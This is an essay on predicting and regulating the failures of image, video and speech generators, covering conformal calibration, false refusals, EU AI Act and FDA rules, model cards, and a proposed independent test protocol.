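The service doesn't know $p$ for a new prompt, so Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues train a predictor to estimate it (*Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, 2025). They then increase $k$ by an amount based on how far the predictor fell short on labelled examples. If the increased $k$ exceeds the maximum number of attempts, the service abstains. Unlike a fixed number of retries, this rule lets the service decline a hard prompt before generating anything.

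Tests on text and code already show the limits of this method. GPT-4o-mini solved about 85% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark within 25 attempts, so no method restricted to those attempts could guarantee a correct answer 95% of the time without abstaining on some problems. The user must also find the correct output in the set, which is easy with four pictures of a dog but tedious with five recordings of an hour-long narration.

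Some conformal methods describe a region of possible values instead of a set of finished outputs. In *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generate many samples, group them into clusters and draw an ellipsoid around each cluster, so that the real value falls inside one of the ellipsoids about 90% of the time. This suits climate models, because their predictions can be compared with one true outcome. But a prompt for twelve cups has countless correct pictures, so a region containing one of them would be little help in judging the picture the user gets.

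### When the assumptions fail

A guarantee based on old requests may no longer hold when users' requests change. Suppose the illustrative service starts to attract harder prompts, and 400 in 1,000 outputs fail instead of 200. The same detector now lets through 100 failures, or 10% of all requests, which is twice the limit the service calibrated it for. The calibration procedure would not reveal the change.

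Yin and colleagues measured a milder version of this. They calibrated a cut-off for single FLUX.1-dev pictures on GenEval 2 and applied it unchanged to four other sets of prompts. The average loss was 0.13 on GenEval 2 and between 0.14 and 0.29 on the others, all under the limit of 0.30.

Even without any change, an average can hide poor service for some users. In the same study, the system returned a picture for only 5% of prompts with nine or ten requirements, and those pictures had an average loss of 0.40. A service could calibrate separately for each kind of prompt, but it would need labelled examples of each.

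Updating the generator can change both how often it fails and what a given score means. When Yin and colleagues transferred a cut-off to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the loss slightly exceeded the limit, and they had to recalibrate. Recalibration takes little computing for images but a lot for video. At the speed that Kwon and colleagues measured for CogVideoX-5B, generating 999 clips would take about 60 hours of computing before anyone could label them.

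The labels may be wrong. If the judge misses a fifth of delivered failures, the 49 it counts in calibration correspond to about 61 real ones. The problem is worse if the judge and the detector tend to miss the same failures, because delivered failures are the ones the detector missed. Human labels are better but not perfect. In Yin and colleagues' check of delivered pictures, two annotators disagreed on 12% of decisions about individual requirements.

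A service can estimate the judge's errors by having people inspect a random sample of the delivered outputs that the judge passed. If the failures the judge missed amount to 2% of all requests, a 5% limit on failures as labeled by the judge is a limit of about 7% on actual failures.

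## Should failure prediction be required before deployment?

A service that can predict some of its failures may still choose to deliver everything. Regulators could impose one of three requirements, each stricter than the last:

- *Publication*: before release, the developer publishes how often the generator fails, with separate rates for wrong counts, malformed hands, skipped sentences and so on.
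- *Warnings*: the service scores every output and attaches a warning to those above a cut-off.
- *Withholding*: the service doesn't deliver outputs above the cut-off.

Publishing a failure rate doesn't strictly require failure prediction, because people can count the failures in a set of test outputs. Warning users about likely failures, or withholding those outputs, requires a score for every output. Users get the same protection whether the score comes from the generator's internal states or from a separate checker, so rule-makers don't need to decide whether the generator itself "knows" anything.

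People in medicine are already publicly calling for something close to the first of these. MedTech Dive reports that the American Medical Association wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, to require ongoing validation of AI tools. The association is also disappointed that the agency has not mandated transparency for AI devices. Dreyer, whose facility has 2,000 scanners, told the same outlet that no single device could realistically work on all of them, so validation is necessary, especially for generative AI. A rule for generators of posters, clips and narrations needs its own justification, because most of their mistakes do far less harm than those of medical devices.

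### Who can see the failure

Only the developer of a closed model can read the warning signals inside it. Developers also have far more examples of what their models produce. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people make more than 3 billion images a week with the company's products and models, so OpenAI could study which requests people keep repeating.

This advantage is smaller for finished pictures, because a customer with a good judge model can count the cups in a picture about as well as the developer can. The argument from access therefore supports requiring developers to give early warnings, or to let outsiders test the model's internal signals, more than it supports requiring them to run checks that anyone could buy.

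Some users can't detect certain errors in the output. A blind person listening to a generated narration won't notice a missing sentence, and a shopkeeper who orders a sign in a language she doesn't read can't check its meaning. A robot that plans with predicted video has no other view of the future to check it against, though C3's confidence maps show that a model can mark doubtful areas for the robot. The FDA has considered similar reasoning for medicine. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that tools for patients may need stronger controls than tools for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise errors.

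Errors can also spread beyond the person who made the picture. A teacher may copy a diagram with two swapped labels for a whole class. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that AI-enabled devices now reconstruct and enhance medical scans as well as interpret them. A radiologist may therefore start from a scan that already contains a false detail.

Failures can also spread through training data. Suppose 30% of the captioned pictures of large groups in a training set come from generators, and 80% of those show the wrong number. Then 24% of the captions used to train the next model would give the wrong count. If the developer screened the generated pictures with a detector that caught 75% of failures and wrongly removed 10% of good pictures, the share would fall to about 7%. For this to work on pictures collected from the web, each file would have to include a failure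 score. OpenAI already attaches metadata and an invisible watermark to show where its images came from, and similar metadata could include the score.

### Objections and replies

Many defects are obvious at a glance. The human raters in SALART-VQA found all the extra fingers and similar defects. A compulsory check on hands would add little for someone who looks at each picture before using it.

But people don't always check what they generate. A shop that generates 10,000 product pictures may publish them without inspecting each one. People who do check can still miss some errors, such as a mislabeled percentage in a chart with clean lettering. This suggests limiting any requirement to predict failures to errors that users are unlikely to notice and outputs that nobody reviews, which would exclude much of what people make for fun.

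False refusals are a more serious problem. If a check wrongly withheld 1% of good pictures from a service making 3 billion a week, its users would lose nearly 30 million pictures a week. As generators improve, an unchanged detector also raises more false alarms for each real failure. A service could let users open withheld pictures anyway, but the rule would then amount to a warning with an extra click. False refusals can be rare for a narrow class of requests, as VisTA showed with edits that are impossible for any model, but no comparable result exists for ordinary mistakes such as miscounting. On present evidence, the risk of false refusals is a good reason not to require withholding for everyday pictures, but it is not a reason to oppose required publication, because publication doesn't block any pictures.

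Failure-prediction scores also become less reliable on new prompts, so a rule could require a test on unseen prompts instead of prescribing a technique. Even then, people may assume that a picture is right because it has no warning. A service could reduce this risk by telling users whether the picture passed the check, failed it, or came from a kind of request the check doesn't cover.

A developer could also game the requirement by defining failure narrowly, training the generator to satisfy the official checker, or declining anything difficult. Suppose 80% of requests are easy and fail 2% of the time, while the other 20% fail half the time, for an overall failure rate of 11.6%. By declining every hard request, the developer could cut the rate among delivered outputs to 2% without improving the generator, even though half of the declined requests would have succeeded. That may be the right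 policy for medicine labels but a poor one for birthday cards. Publishing coverage and false refusals beside the failure rate makes the trade-off visible. Secret prompts and human labels make it harder to define failure narrowly or train to the checker, though a developer can still tune a model to whatever types of failure the test names.

The last objection is that anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the check. Safeguards against abuse have the same problem, since users have a reason to remove a filter that blocks a picture they want. But someone who wants a picture of twelve cups has no reason to remove a check that counts them, unless it is slow or often wrong. Independent testers could publish the failure rate without the developer's cooperation, because they can download the same weights and measure it. A duty to warn users or withhold outputs likely to fail could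 apply to companies that host the model, but it would not cover people who run it at home.

### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring publication, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices.

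The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for particular groups of people. For an image system, they could state that accuracy falls sharply above ten objects. But the duty covers the system's general performance and does not extend to whether a particular image is wrong.

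*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and as much resilience to errors as possible, but sets no numerical threshold. It lists backup or fail-safe plans among the ways to achieve robustness, so a provider could choose to withhold doubtful outputs, but the article doesn't require this. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025) treats what counts as appropriate accuracy as an open question, partly because the Act covers so many techniques and uses.

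These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, cites delays in preparing technical standards. It also clarifies that a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Quality control unrelated to safety doesn't count, so a program that checks posters for spelling would fall outside the definition. A program meant to stop a robot from hitting people would seem to meet it.

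| EU rule | What it covers | Applies from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 15 | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 if built into regulated products | Appropriate accuracy, with figures in the instructions |
| Article 50(2) | Generators of synthetic images, audio, video and text | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | A machine-readable mark of artificial origin |
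| New bans in Article 5 | Generators of non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | No such systems on the market, and safeguards where such output is foreseeable |

The later dates for high-risk systems come from the Act's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the date for the new bans comes from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

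Article 50 does apply to general image, audio and video generators, but it concerns where the content came from. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that outputs must carry marks that let software detect them as AI-generated. Companies that publish deepfakes must also label them in a way people can notice without special tools. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 50 doesn't require outputs to match the prompt, so a picture of eleven cups made from a prompt for twelve complies as long as it has the mark.

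The new bans in Article 5 are a closer precedent for withholding. Providers may not market a generator when forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and they lack reasonable safeguards. The amending regulation lists output controls and filtering among the possible safeguards. The criteria for judging them are the state of the art and whether they demonstrably reduce the risk, with allowance for how the provider releases the model, including as open source. Much of that wording would suit a rule on failures. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gets a request for twenty desks wrong, the error is foreseeable and reproducible. But lawmakers adopted the bans to protect the people in the pictures from abuse, and a miscount rarely harms anyone so seriously.

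In the United States, the FDA regulates software intended for medical purposes, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This includes software that reconstructs a patient's scan, but not a general image generator, even if a student uses it to draw a heart. The agency exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but the exemption doesn't cover anything intended to process or analyse a medical image, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*.

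The FDA's guidance on AI devices was still a draft in April 2026. Its section on monitoring after release addresses hallucination and loss of accuracy over time, according to MedTech Dive. In August, the agency published a separate discussion paper on generative devices. It contains 26 questions, proposes no policy changes and isn't draft guidance, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Comments closed on 19 October.

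The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* includes sFRC, a program that looks for failures in individual images by labeling patches of a CT or MRI reconstruction as hallucinated. In a test on MRI, its labels fully overlapped with the regions that a separate method had identified. However, sFRC works by comparing a reconstruction with one that standard methods produce from complete scan data. A developer can collect such data for testing, but a hospital that uses AI to shorten scans won't have it for each patient. The tool can therefore help measure a failure rate before release, but it can't warn a radiologist about an individual patient's scan.

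None of these rules requires a general image, video or speech generator to predict its failures, warn about them or withhold the results.

### What developers publish

Developers already describe their models in documents called system cards or model cards. The figures in OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 all concern forbidden content, broken down into nine categories such as violence and self-harm. The larger model blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts and 9.2% of the political ones. The card gives no rates for wrong counts, garbled text or malformed hands.

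The card also leaves out false refusals on harmless prompts, because OpenAI designed every prompt in that test to produce a violation. A competence check could still run where OpenAI's safety model already inspects each finished picture, but it would need a different judge and cut-off.

OpenAI did test one kind of competence when it assessed biological and cyber risks. Its staff had the model write its reasoning and a final answer inside a picture, then graded the answer. According to the card, which gives no scores, neither version of the model reached the company's threshold for high risk. Using the same method with harmless questions would measure how often the model's infographics are wrong.

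Google DeepMind is more open about weaknesses but describes them in words. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) lists poor small text, imperfect consistency of characters and occasional confusion between left and right. Its numbers are Elo scores, which come from people choosing between pairs of pictures. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that model $A$ beats model $B$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

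For editing text in pictures, the model scored 961 in its thinking mode and Nano Banana 2 scored 1107, so people would prefer Nano Banana 2's picture about 70% of the time. The scores help in choosing between the two models, but the gap could be the same whether the models misspell one sign in a hundred or one in two. The card mentions an automatic rating of factual accuracy among its methods, but its results tables don't include one.

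Google DeepMind's cards for video and audio follow a similar pattern. *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) reports that the model won 54.6% of comparisons with Veo 3.1 Fast across 1,000 text prompts. *Lyria 3* (2026), on a music generator, claims better audio fidelity and closer adherence to prompts than the previous version, but gives no figures and has no section on limitations. *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) warns that the translation may switch voices after long pauses or get stuck on one when several people speak quickly. It gives no rates for either problem and refers readers to a separate document for its evaluation.

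These cards fall slightly short of what a publication requirement would demand. OpenAI publishes rates for each safety category, and Google DeepMind names the types of error that matter to users. A useful card would combine the two by publishing a rate for each of those error types.

### A test that developers could run

A test has to start with a list of named failures and a rule for identifying each one. "Poor anatomy" is too vague, but two people can check whether "a person has more or fewer than five visible fingers on a fully visible hand, unless the prompt asks for it." Other entries might be a wrong count between one and ten, a wrong count between 11 and 25, a fact attached to the wrong item, a skipped sentence, or a requested event that never happens in a video. Impossible requests need their own category, because declining them is correct.

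An independent tester then writes prompts the developer has not seen and generates several outputs from each. This tests whether the score can distinguish bad outputs from good ones for the same prompt, or only identifies hard prompts.

The tester should use the complete product, including any prompt rewriting and automatic retries. The FDA's discussion paper similarly proposes evaluating "the final user-facing device" for medical devices, and not the underlying model alone, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The tester also needs the outputs that the product withheld, to tell false refusals from correct ones. If the product declines before generating anything, the developer has to let the tester run the generator with the check turned off.

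At least two people then label each output without seeing its failure score, and the results include how often they disagreed. For each type of failure, every output falls into one of four groups:

| | Good | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | $a$ | $b$ |
| Withheld | $c$ | $d$ |

Four figures follow from these counts:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{a+b}{a+b+c+d}, \qquad \text{delivered failures} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

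$$\text{false refusals} = \frac{c}{a+c}, \qquad \text{failures caught} = \frac{d}{b+d}$$

To be useful, a check has to give a clearly lower selective risk than withholding the same number of outputs at random. If a service only gives warnings, the same comparison applies to flagged outputs instead of withheld ones.

The share of failures caught is the hardest of these to measure, because good generators rarely fail. Suppose testers label 2,500 pictures and find 100 failures (4%), of which the check catches 75. The true share could plausibly be from 66% to 82%. If two people each spend 30 seconds on every picture, the labeling takes about 42 hours of work in total. A large developer can afford that, but it covers only one type of failure.

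Harder prompts provide more failures for the same effort, but they make the generator look worse than it is in normal use. The tester can correct for this by weighting each category's failure rate $r_k$ by its share of real requests $w_k$:

$$r = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

If 95% of requests are simple and fail 2% of the time, and 5% ask for large counts and fail 80% of the time, the overall failure rate is 5.9%. A test with equal numbers of each would give 41%. The developer should publish the separate rates as well, since a company that makes only seating plans will care about the 80% rate.

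Each update to the generator, the prompt rewriter or the checker requires a new test, so developers would have to test often. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists cards for four image models, dated between November 2025 and October 2026.

OpenAI's card uses McNemar's test, a suitable method for comparing versions. The tester gives both versions the same prompts and looks only at those where one version succeeded and the other failed. If the versions are equally good, each should succeed on about half of these. Suppose the update fixes 14 old failures but introduces 30 new ones. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the update has probably made the product worse. Small changes in rare failures are much harder to detect. In OpenAI's test, the share of forbidden pictures that got through fell from 1.64% to 1.09%, and even that drop wasn't statistically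 significant.

Reusing prompts is a problem for closed models, because the developer's servers receive every prompt in the first test and the developer could train on them before the second. The tester should therefore reuse some prompts for comparison and replace the rest each time. If the product improves on the old prompts but not on the new ones, the developer has probably tuned it to the test.
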